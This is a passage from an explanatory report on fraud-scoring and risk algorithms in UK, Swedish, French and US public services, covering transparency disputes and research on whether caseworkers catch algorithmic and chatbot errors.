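For the fairness assessment, DWP compared how likely the model was to refer requests from different groups and how likely staff were to refuse the advance after a referral. A figure of 2 means a group was twice as likely as the comparison group to be referred or refused.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral led to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
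| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred, but they made up 0.1% of the data and qualify for the benefit only in unusual circumstances.

Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and staff refuse 20 of them. (The 100 and the 20 are invented, because DWP gives only ratios.) The other 80 people had a genuine request held up. Under DWP's ratios, the model would refer 280 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65 and staff would refuse about 32, so about 248 people would have a genuine request held up, about three times as many as in the younger group.

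DWP regards a difference between groups as a good sign if both measures move in the same direction, because the model is then selecting more cases where there is more fraud. It concedes that the measures do not do this for the older groups and that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect", and it has promised to retrain the model. Staff refused about the same share of referrals for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. That is better, but if the base figures were the same, 183 in every 10,000 non-UK nationals would still have a genuine request delayed, compared with 80 in every 10,000 UK nationals.

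The department kept the model running and judged that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination. It pointed out that fraudsters lie about who they are, so a high fraud rate among requests in the name of 20-year-olds is weak evidence about real 20-year-olds. It also found that advances the model referred and staff approved arrived a median of one day later than those that went straight through. That is a short delay, but half of these people waited at least that long, and the department does not publish the longest delays.

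Age was the only legally protected characteristic on which DWP could test the model for discrimination. It asks claimants about their ethnicity and other characteristics in an optional questionnaire, but uses the answers only if at least 70% of a group responds. Too few of the people the model rated as high risk had answered. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Publishing more of the existing documents would not show whether the model discriminates on the untested characteristics, because DWP doesn't know either.

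### Seventeen blank fields

The public record is part of a UK scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies fill in a template to describe the algorithms they use. Ministers introduced it in 2021, and publication has been mandatory for central government since 2024, though under guidance rather than law. Trendall counted 125 records in April 2026, all but nine of them less than 16 months old.

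DWP published its record of the advances model in December 2025, after years of pressure from campaigners. In 17 fields it entered only a reference to section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets public bodies withhold information that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. The withheld fields include the datasets, which might conceivably help a fraudster. They also include the model's name and version, how much data it was trained on, how DWP cleaned the data, who can see it, and how often the department uses the model.

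Most of this seems of little use to a benefit cheat. Details of how the department stores data could help a hacker, which is a separate and reasonable worry. But the scale of use was already public, because Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* had reported, from internal documents, that the model scores almost a million requests a year. The campaign group also found that the department had refused to name even the coding languages it uses and was withholding facts it had previously disclosed.

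Caroline Selman, a researcher at the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework". Someone whose freedom of information request is refused on crime grounds can complain and have the refusal examined, but nobody has that right when a department leaves a field blank in a transparency record.

An agency can also show confidential information to an inspector instead of the public. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, inspected the advances model in this way. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), its staff visited DWP, saw classified data and came away assured that the model does not use nationality or anything similar. The IMA closed the case in August.

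That assurance is useful, since no outsider could have checked the inputs. But the IMA also concluded that the EU citizens it protects are at no increased risk of disadvantage, a year after DWP had found that the model was 2.27 times as likely to refer foreign nationals. A model can easily have that effect without using nationality if it uses facts that differ between nationalities. The IMA may have seen figures for EU citizens that support its conclusion, but it cannot publish them, so the people it protects cannot check it.

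### What to tell people under review

DWP has also disclosed that it is testing a second model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review. In these reviews, staff ask claimants to prove that they are receiving the right amount. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that, according to DWP, the model only helps to choose cases and staff make every decision. The department credits the programme with preventing £1.7 billion in incorrect payments so far.

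The reviews demand more of claimants than a one-day delay does. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów* reports that staff reassess more than a million awards a year and that claimants have 14 days to send their evidence, sometimes including documents that are years old, or risk losing the benefit. Its source, a research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab, found that only 21% of reviews turn up a payment error. That figure covers the programme in general, not the new model, but it is a baseline for judging the trial. If the model can't do clearly better than 21%, it would make the process more secret without sparing anyone a review.

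The Lab wants DWP to give claimants better reasons for a review, ask for less evidence and review no one more than once a year. DWP says some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the reason for one review reveals much less than the formula that selects all of them. Suppose DWP picks Ruth's claim for review because the wages she reported for March differ from her employer's figure. It has to ask for her March payslips anyway, so a cheat would learn almost nothing new from being told about the difference. Ruth would learn which document matters, and might avoid a fortnight of searching for old bank statements. The selection is harder to explain if a model picked her because of a combination of ten facts, since there may be no discrepancy to mention. DWP could still tell her that a statistical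 model had selected her claim, and what kind of information it used.

DWP is quite open about another fraud check. It announced in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that banks would flag accounts suggesting that a claimant has undeclared savings or has stayed abroad too long. Anyone who reads this could move their savings to an account the bank does not check. DWP evidently accepted that risk, and the minister's warning that fraudsters "should be looking over their shoulder" suggests it hopes the publicity will deter them.

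### Sweden's refusals

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish social insurance agency, was more secretive than DWP. From 2013 it used machine learning to score people who claimed benefits, including temporary parental benefit, which parents receive when they stay home with a sick child. A high score automatically led to an investigation.

Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes journalists' three-year effort to get information about the agency's algorithms. They sent dozens of freedom of information requests, starting in October 2021, and went to court twice. The agency refused to say how many people its algorithms had flagged or whether it had trained them on random samples. As a test, the journalists asked for figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it told them the figures were confidential.

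The journalists eventually bypassed the agency by obtaining the data behind a 2018 report from Sweden's social insurance inspectorate. The report had concluded that the parental benefit model did not treat applicants equally, a finding that Försäkringskassan rejected. The data covered more than 6,000 people whom the model had flagged in 2017. With advice from eight academics, the journalists ran standard fairness tests. The model had selected too many women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a degree, and members of these groups who had done nothing wrong were more likely to be flagged than others who had done nothing wrong.

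That analysis would not have helped a parent to cheat, because it needed only the characteristics of the people the model had flagged and the results of the investigations. Försäkringskassan could have run the same tests and published the totals. Anders Viseth, who oversees the agency's fraud algorithm, told the journalists he did not think the agency needed to be more open. He also argued that an investigation is no disadvantage because a person makes the final decision, although the agency delays payments while it investigates.

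The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. According to its formal decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), Försäkringskassan replied in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November because there was nothing left to examine. It did not rule on whether the model had been lawful, so the people the model had flagged over the years never got an official answer.

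The agency told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*) that it had suspended the model to check it against the EU's new AI law. It added that it had no plans to bring the model back because employers now report absences to it directly, and it expects those reports to be fairly accurate. This weakens the old case for secrecy, because a parent who claims to have been at home on a day she worked cannot get around her employer's record by knowing that the agency will check it.

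### France's published weights

CNAF, the French family benefits fund, pays benefits to 13.8 million households and scores each of them every month. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, asked for the source code. Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* reports that CNAF refused, saying disclosure would compromise the fight against fraud. In December 2022, the commission that rules on access to official documents decided that CNAF could withhold the current version but had to release earlier ones. The group received the 2011 and 2014 versions, with the criteria still in use blacked out.

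Even with these, the group could run invented households through the model. It found that a household's score rose as its circumstances became more precarious, and published the results in November 2023. In October 2024, the group and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring.

CNAF then changed its mind and published the code for its next model in January 2026. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents publication as a way to strengthen public trust. Its technical note, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), lists every input and its weight. The model is a logistic regression designed to detect overpayments of at least €600 lasting at least six months. One version, with 17 inputs, covers the period before the government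 began pre-filling claimants' income declarations, and another, with 11, covers the period since.

The note gives the weights as odds ratios, which multiply a household's odds of a large overpayment. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not.) With these, Ruth could work out most of her own score if she lived in France. In the newer version, an in-work supplement of more than €250 a month multiplies the odds by 2.6, and total benefits of between €200 and €1,400 a month multiply them by 1.8:

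2.6 × 1.8 ≈ 4.7

If a household with neither had a 5% risk (an invented figure), hers would be about 20%. Another input would matter a great deal to someone with irregular hours. If she had corrected the pre-filled income downwards in at least two quarters, by more than €150 a month on average, and the specialist unit had not checked the corrections, her odds would be multiplied by a further 2.9 and her risk would be about 42%. CNAF told its ethics committee that such corrections are rare and mostly wrong, but hers might have been right, and an honest claimant can now see that it is worth keeping her payslips.

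Publication has also made the argument with CNAF more precise. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* cites the fund's own statistics for 2024, which show that single parents were 16% of recipients but 49% of the people checked because of their score. The previous model was in use that year. France's rights ombudsman told the court that there seemed to be a presumption of indirect discrimination against people in poverty, according to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*.

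CNAF answers that mistakes are more common among poor households because their benefits depend on income they declare every quarter. Its note gives some support to this. In the random sample used to build the model, 42% of households with the highest in-work supplements had a large overpayment, compared with 11% of households without the supplement. The campaigners can reply that a complicated form should be simplified, but both sides can now argue about the same numbers.

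Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports La Quadrature du Net's complaint that CNAF still has not released the training data, the files of 12,000 households. Protecting privacy is a better reason for withholding these files than preventing fraud, and the totals in the note partly make up for their absence. Secrecy about the version of the model in use when the campaigners sued is harder to justify, because a cheat could hardly profit from a formula that CNAF no longer uses. In *Mémoire en observations*, the campaigners' written argument to the court, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh complains that CNAF was still defending the secrecy of its code on 20 January, five days after it had put the new code online, and had not yet answered a request for the old code.

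By then 25 organisations had joined the case. One of them, the European anti-racism network ENAR, expected a public hearing in spring 2026. The court does not appear to have published a ruling since.

France's unemployment agency, France Travail, has not followed CNAF's example. It is testing a decision tree that picks out jobseekers who may not be looking hard enough for work. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail déploie un outil de profilage algorithmique* (2026) includes an internal document that lists the 26 inputs but not the rules that combine them. Without the rules, the group cannot run test households as it did with CNAF's code, so it cannot tell which jobseekers the tool singles out.

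### What a cheat could use

The anti-gaming argument should be taken seriously because fraudsters do adapt. The 100,000 suspected false claims for UK advances came soon after DWP removed the face-to-face appointment, though they did not depend on a published formula.

The invented score from the previous section shows what a cheat would gain from each kind of disclosure. Ruth's total of −1.4 gave a probability of 20%, and the agency reviewed every claim above 15%. Suppose a cheat has the same total. If she knows only that income changes are among the inputs, she can guess that fewer changes would lower her score. If she also knows that each change adds 0.3, she can compare hiding one with her other options. She must also know the threshold to work out that hiding one change would leave her just above it, at 15.4%, and that hiding two would put her below it, at 12%.

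| Information | How much it would help a cheat |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the model | Hardly at all |
| Share of flagged people who did nothing wrong | Not at all |
| Share of fraud that the model misses | A little, if it persuades people that they will get away with it |
| List of inputs | Somewhat, if people can easily change them |
| Weights | More, for the same inputs |
| Threshold for review | Most, when combined with the weights |

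Even knowing the weights does not help a cheat who cannot change the inputs without losing money, and most of CNAF's inputs are of this kind. A French household could lower its score by declaring an income of more than twice the minimum wage, but it would then lose most of the benefits it was trying to get. The input on income corrections is easier to exploit, since a cheat who has read the note could keep each false correction just under €150 a month, though this also limits how much she can steal. CNAF excluded data on claimants' behaviour, such as how often they log in or phone, for ethical reasons, which also removed some of the inputs that would have been easiest to fake.

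One such input on France Travail's list is whether a jobseeker's CV is visible on its website. Someone who isn't looking for work could upload one in a few minutes. If many people did so, the input would stop being useful, but the agency would have a lot more CVs, which it wanted people to upload anyway.

Some systems have no fixed threshold to disclose. CNAF's inspectors work down a list ranked by score, and how far they get depends on how many inspectors there are and how they plan their visits. Even a cheat who knew every weight would not know what score would lead to an inspection that month.

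Openness is probably hardest to justify for UK advances. The applicants are new, DWP often pays them on the same day, and much of what it knows about them is what they have just typed in. Someone it turns down can apply again, so an organised group can already learn by trial and error, and knowing the model's weights would make that faster. DWP therefore has a decent case for withholding the weights and the threshold, but not for withholding the number of referrals or the share that staff reject, which would show whether the model is any good.

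There is little evidence on either side about what happens after disclosure. In its record, DWP cites a legal exemption but gives no example of fraudsters using published criteria, and Försäkringskassan told Computer Weekly only that details "could enable individuals to bypass detection". In France, CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), the minutes of its ethics committee, records that the new model found large overpayments more accurately than the secret one it replaced. But CNAF ran those tests between April and July 2025, before anyone outside the agency could read the weights, so they show only that a model fit for publication need not be worse than a secret one.

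CNAF is well placed to test whether people have started to game its formula, because it checks 6,000 households at random every year, whatever their scores. That is far too few to deter fraud, but if people are gaming the formula, large overpayments should become more common among the households it rates as low-risk. DWP could run the same test on the low-risk requests that it already sends to staff.

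## Can caseworkers catch the system's mistakes?

Random checks can show an agency how often its model is wrong, but they do little for the individual claimants affected by its mistakes. To correct those mistakes, agencies rely on their staff, who can help only if they can tell when the software is wrong.

To catch a mistake, a reviewer needs to know something the software doesn't. If a model flags the month when Ruth had two paydays, a reviewer who sees only the payroll total has no grounds to disagree. The payslips would give her grounds, but she needs enough time to open them and the authority to clear the claim without having to argue for it. She also needs to find out how her earlier decisions turned out, which is probably the hardest of these to arrange. Usually nobody looks at a claim again after she clears it, so she never learns whether the model was right.

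### When a second look adds errors

Reviewers make mistakes of their own. Suppose software decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 500 wrong results and 9,500 correct ones. A caseworker reviews them all, catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct results. (All the figures here are invented.)

Errors she misses: 500 − 200 = 300

Errors she adds: 2% × 9,500 = 190

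Total after review: 490

The agency has checked 10,000 cases and reduced the number of errors from 500 to 490. At ten minutes a case, that is about 167 hours of work for each error removed.

Wrongly overturning 2% of correct results sounds harmless, but there are 19 correct results for every wrong one. Review therefore reduces the total only if the reviewer's catch rate is more than 19 times her rate of wrongly overturning results. Hers is 20 times. The same reviewer would be very useful with worse software and harmful with better software:

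| Software's error rate | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 258 |
| 5% | 500 | 490 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,360 |

An agency that improves its software could therefore make its review step counterproductive, even though its staff work as carefully as before. Its managers might not notice, because many changes can look like vigorous oversight. In the 5% case, the reviewer changes 390 results, but 190 of them were already right.

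Reviewing fewer, better-chosen cases helps. If the agency picked out 1,000 cases in which the software is wrong a quarter of the time, the same reviewer would catch 100 errors and introduce 15 new ones. The total number of errors would fall to 415, with a tenth of the work. A confidence score like the one in Germany's job-advert tool could help find those cases, if the software does make more errors when its confidence is low.

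The totals also weight all errors equally. If the 200 errors she caught were wrongful refusals and the 190 she added were small overpayments, most people would call the review a success.

### Policies that assume reviewers will notice

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. They include laws, bills and official guidance, along with manuals and court rulings on American risk scores. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that research supports none of these approaches.

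An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Giving that person real discretion to overrule the system goes further, but Green cites experiments in which people who departed from an algorithm's advice usually made the result worse. Evidence from police and courts also shows people misjudging when to trust an algorithm. Police in London thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges trusted the algorithm too little, and often detained defendants who had been recommended for release based on a risk score.

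Some of those judges were also harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Researchers call this selective adherence, which means following advice only when it fits one's beliefs about a group. If the reviewer in the example behaved this way, a large share of her 190 new errors might fall on one group of claimants, which would not be visible in the total of 490.

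Under the documents that call for meaningful involvement, reviewers generally need to understand how the system works, weigh all the relevant information and be free to disagree. But interpretable models may not make caseworkers better reviewers. In some of the experiments that Green cites, explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and people who could see how a model worked became worse at spotting its errors. Explanations can still help claimants. Ruth knows what she earned in March, so an explanation that mentions the wrong figure can help her spot the mistake even if her caseworker would have missed it.

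Green's second complaint is that these policies make matters worse by reassuring people. An agency can adopt a tool that it doesn't trust, promise that staff will correct it, and blame the staff when they don't. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it just a "second opinion" when critics objected. Green would require agencies, before using a tool, to justify it in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it in practice, and to win public approval.

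Much of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks, policing and criminal courts, and little from benefit offices. Green accepts that better design might help. In some experiments, people did better when they had to make a provisional decision before seeing the algorithm's. Green also mentions an exception to the general pattern, the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

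### Allegheny's faulty scores

When someone phones the hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the worker has seen a county score from 1 to 20 that summarises the family's records but does not take the call into account. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

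For a time, some of the scores were wrong because the database returned zeros in place of the correct values. This fault created a natural experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

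The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but the share of the highest-risk group that they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also used their own judgment. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings support these choices, since they accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

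Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. When the screen wrongly labeled an investigation mandatory, they went ahead with one 57% of the time, not much below the 66% for all cases with that label. Some of those calls may have justified an investigation whatever the score. But a worker who wanted to decline had to persuade a supervisor, and would have felt responsible for a terrible mistake if she was wrong.

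De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they had heard the caller's account, could see the correct history in the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. People hired later might not have the same habits. The screen showed the score but not the reasons for it. A list of inputs might have helped someone notice the zeros, or it might have convinced workers that they no longer needed to check the records.

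The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from the recalculated one, so it did not test whether the model itself was accurate. Most of the faulty scores were also close to the recalculated ones. Some recalculated scores drew on details that had changed since the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. This could make workers look more perceptive than they were, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered much less than the zeros.

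### A trial that used hospital records

The best evidence that people and a score can work well together comes from a large county in Colorado. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They could look up a score like Allegheny's for only about half of the families, chosen at random. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. The teams were free to ignore the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the decisions where they could see it.

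Grimon and Mills then matched the children to hospital records from across the state. Children in the group without scores averaged 0.21 later hospital visits for injury. Access to the score reduced that by 0.06, or 29%, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, not by investigating more families or more of those with high scores. They investigated about 30% whether or not they saw a score. When they saw one, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards, and caseworkers were nearly twice as likely to find an injury among the children they did investigate.

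The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When a score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings, custody, and what was new or urgent about the report. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the call. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the team noted uncertainty or the discussion lasted more than 15 minutes.

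This is slightly different from catching the algorithm's mistakes, but one result comes close to showing that. Teams sometimes decided against investigating children who had the maximum score of 20. Those children later suffered far more harm than average if the team hadn't seen the score, but did much better if it had, so teams that knowingly disagreed with a high score were usually right. The result is based on few children and is only weakly significant.

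The trial also found the opposite of selective adherence. Teams that weren't shown the scores were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a lower-risk Black child than another child with a similar score. When teams saw the scores, the gap almost disappeared. But only about 170 Black children took part, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 29% fall. It comes from 3,431 children whose families entered the trial in its first year, a subgroup that Grimon and Mills did not specify in advance, although they report similar results for the full sample. The fall was in injuries of all kinds, but hospital visits that doctors coded as maltreatment were rare and hardly changed. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing any number, whatever it was, prompted the teams to think harder about family history.

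A newer study of a similar tool is less encouraging. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) compared teams in another western US county, where a technical limitation meant that morning teams could see the scores but afternoon teams could not. They report that teams with access investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families and handled more of them through a gentler, less formal process. Decisions about high-risk families did not change, and the effects faded over time even though teams consulted the tool more often.

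The comparison is weaker than it first appears. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a method that compares how much morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived, but later concede that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. Morning and afternoon teams also received different kinds of reports. In the raw figures, the morning teams investigated more families (48% against 37%), so the reported reduction depends on statistical adjustments. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool used in the Colorado trial, and might have been expected to hope for a bigger effect.

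One of their results does look like automation bias. The screen coloured each score from green to red. Families just above the line between orange and red had almost the same predicted risk as families just below it, but teams were more likely to investigate them, and to do so formally. Most of the other colour changes had no such effect.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

A caseworker can weigh a risk score against everything else she knows, but she often asks a language model a question because she doesn't know the answer, and the model replies in good prose. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that reply is wrong. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people claim benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, such as whether a client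 can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions were hard because the researchers based them on errors that government auditors had found in real cases.

A control group of 31 caseworkers answered without help and got 49% of the questions right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance to set the chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels, from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots got 57% right, and those with the most accurate got 76%.

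On average, then, even a poor chatbot helped, but the results for individual questions are more worrying. The table covers the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the accuracy above which caseworkers would do better with a chatbot than without one.

| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to help |
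|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Most caseworkers would have got the hard questions wrong anyway, so a bad suggestion does little harm there and a good one helps a lot. Bad suggestions are very damaging on easy questions, because they lead caseworkers to abandon answers they knew. The 81% figure is rough because it rests on only four easy questions. Still, it suggests that an agency might do better to offer a chatbot for obscure rules and let staff handle routine ones without it.

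The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad. Their ratings of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed did not depend noticeably on the chatbot's quality, so they trusted bad chatbots too much and good ones too little. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they missed about a third of the hard questions. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better than others. The suggestions also saved almost no time, as the median answer took 37 seconds with a chatbot and 38 without.

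The test conditions made errors hard to catch. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, and the suggestions did not link to the rules. More than a third of participants also failed a check on whether they were reading carefully, although Gosciak and colleagues reasonably suspect that caseworkers in busy offices are no more attentive. On the other hand, the test made the chatbots easier to use than they would be in practice, since caseworkers did not have to write their own prompts or interpret a rambling answer. The real chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right and 76% of a subset that the researchers rewrote as open questions.

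Nava's own account is more positive. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves accuracy by 40%. This is the relative gain in the experiment, where accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points from a base of 49%. They also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in six organisations, using a chatbot that cited its sources. About 65% of those with access tried it, and they entered an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined as the pilot went on. Perhaps staff found that they didn't need the chatbot, or didn't trust it, as with the Connecticut robot. Either way, an accuracy gain in a test does little for claimants if their caseworkers have stopped using the tool.

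A more general experiment, *Confirmation bias* (2025), found that people who had seen a language model's guess moved their own answers towards it but became no more accurate overall, though they moved less when the model was wrong. People who also saw the model's arguments coped better with wrong guesses than people who didn't, which partly conflicts with the research that made Green sceptical of explanations. The participants were not caseworkers, and the model was a version of GPT-3.5, which newer models have long surpassed. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but there is no obvious reason why the remaining ones would be easier to spot.

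### Reading the summary instead of the file

Caseworkers in Allegheny could catch bad scores because they could easily open the original records. Language models could weaken that protection if staff start reading summaries instead of the files. Summaries are attractive because case files can run to hundreds of pages, and earlier research found that homelessness caseworkers would value help summarising them. Chen and colleagues list a tool for summarising client calls among Nava's prototypes.

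*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), a Canadian study, gives some idea of what such tools miss. The researchers worked with a large child welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families under supervision for too long. Each family has a plan with goals, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers had a language model read the caseworkers' notes and pick out those that mentioned progress towards these goals. The model ran on local computers to protect privacy.

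The model could identify progress and gaps in the work, but it missed changes of direction that take professional judgement to recognise, and those were the cases where staff would most have wanted a warning. Such changes are harder to identify from case notes. A note that the father attended a course is easy to match to his goal, but whether he has changed may depend on a remark about how the children behaved when he came into the room, in a note that may not mention anger at all.

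Moon and colleagues tested a tool that tracks cases rather than one that writes notes, but a summary also requires choices about what matters, and these are made before the reviewer sees anything. Suppose Ruth's file contains a message explaining that two paydays fell in March, and the summary says only that her income rose that month. The reviewer can check a false statement against the payslips, but this summary is accurate, so she has no reason to look for the missing explanation.

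The damage is greater if the software that recommends a decision relies on the same summary. The reviewer's agreement then provides almost no extra assurance, because she is judging the recommendation on the evidence that produced it. In the earlier example, she caught 200 of 500 errors. Suppose half of the 500 came from facts missing from the summary, and she can catch none of those. If she catches the rest at the same rate as before, she corrects 100 errors. She still wrongly overturns 190 correct results, so the total rises to 590 errors, compared with 500 for the software alone.

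Summaries can also obscure the difference between what somebody claimed and what was proved. They can present a neighbour's suspicion, an old and disputed overpayment and a bank record with equal confidence. If the agency keeps the summary of an interview but deletes the recording, nobody can recover that difference on appeal.

An agency could link every sentence in a summary to the page it came from, as Nava's chatbot does with its sources. This makes checking easier but doesn't show what the summary left out, and staff who follow every link will save little time. A better check would be to give one caseworker the summary and another the full file for a sample of cases, and see how often their decisions differ.

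### When staff cannot change the result

Since reviewers add errors as well as removing them, an agency might decide to stop them from changing the result. The earlier calculation seems to support this. Without review, errors rise from 490 to 500, and the agency saves 1,667 hours.

But the total is made up of different people. The 200 claimants whose errors the reviewer would have caught now have to appeal, and some of those errors will be glaring. Anyone who met the Arkansas amputee would have known that "no foot problems" was a mistake. If the person who meets the claimant can't correct such a mistake, the claimant has to, and claimants are often badly placed to do so. Twelve of the laws and bills in Green's survey give people a right to ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision. Green points out that this helps only after the harm is done, and helps only people who know about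 the right and have the means to use it.

Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the Colorado county had used the score alone to decide which children to investigate, choosing the 30% with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the children would have fared no better than they did under teams with access to the score, and possibly a little worse. A milder rule, requiring an investigation for every score of 20, would have increased investigations by a fifth and brought a modest benefit.

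The score could not have replaced the teams, because it does not include the new report. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. If a system leaves out a fact that is decisive under the law, someone needs the power to overrule it.

The case for letting staff change the result is weaker when the software has all the facts and the rule leaves no room for judgement. Dutch child benefit depends largely on a child's age, and a caseworker who adjusted the amount by hand would mostly add errors. An agency can reasonably stop staff from changing such a calculation, provided they can still correct the data it uses, such as a wrong date of birth.

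An agency can also let caseworkers override the system but require approval or a written reason. Allegheny's call workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline a "mandatory" investigation, and still declined about a third of them. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that teams investigate high-scoring families unless they write down a reason not to. These requirements discourage careless overrides but also justified ones, especially at the end of a long day.

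### Why the studies disagree

The results look contradictory partly because the studies measured different things. The chatbot experiment measured whether people noticed particular wrong answers, while the Colorado trial measured whether decisions improved overall when people had a score. People can miss wrong answers and still make better decisions overall. In the chatbot experiment, caseworkers accepted wrong suggestions but still did better on average than those who had no suggestions.

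The biggest practical difference is probably access to other information. Call workers in Allegheny had the caller's account and the original records. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had only their memory, on questions they would have got wrong half the time. A benefits reviewer could be in either position, depending on whether her screen lets her open the payslips or just shows a recommendation.

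Whether caseworkers catch mistakes also depends on how much time they have and whether they work with others. Colorado's teams discussed each family together, sometimes for more than a quarter of an hour, while the chatbot's users worked alone and spent well under a minute on a question. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely more on automated advice, and having to answer for their decisions made them rely on it less. This is a problem for benefit offices with a backlog, which are under the most pressure to adopt the tools and have the least time to check them.

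The type of task may also affect whether people trust an algorithm too much or too little. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, most research on automation bias involves questions with a knowable answer, such as whether a cockpit warning is right or what disease a patient has. People are more inclined to distrust algorithms when the task is to predict what somebody will do. Whether Ruth's overtime counts as income has a knowable answer, so caseworkers may be less likely to catch a mistake in her case than the child protection results suggest.

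An agency could test its own staff instead of relying on other people's studies. It could mix deliberately wrong recommendations with correct ones in the review queue, and stop the wrong ones before they affect anyone. It could then measure how many errors staff catch and how many correct recommendations they wrongly change, the two rates on which the calculation depends. DWP already does something similar by mixing low-risk requests into its reviewers' queue.

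Even good reviewers may correct errors case by case without recognising the fault that causes them. Allegheny's call workers made up for many of the wrong scores, but they do not seem to have realised that the database was returning zeros.

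## How long do systemic errors stay hidden?

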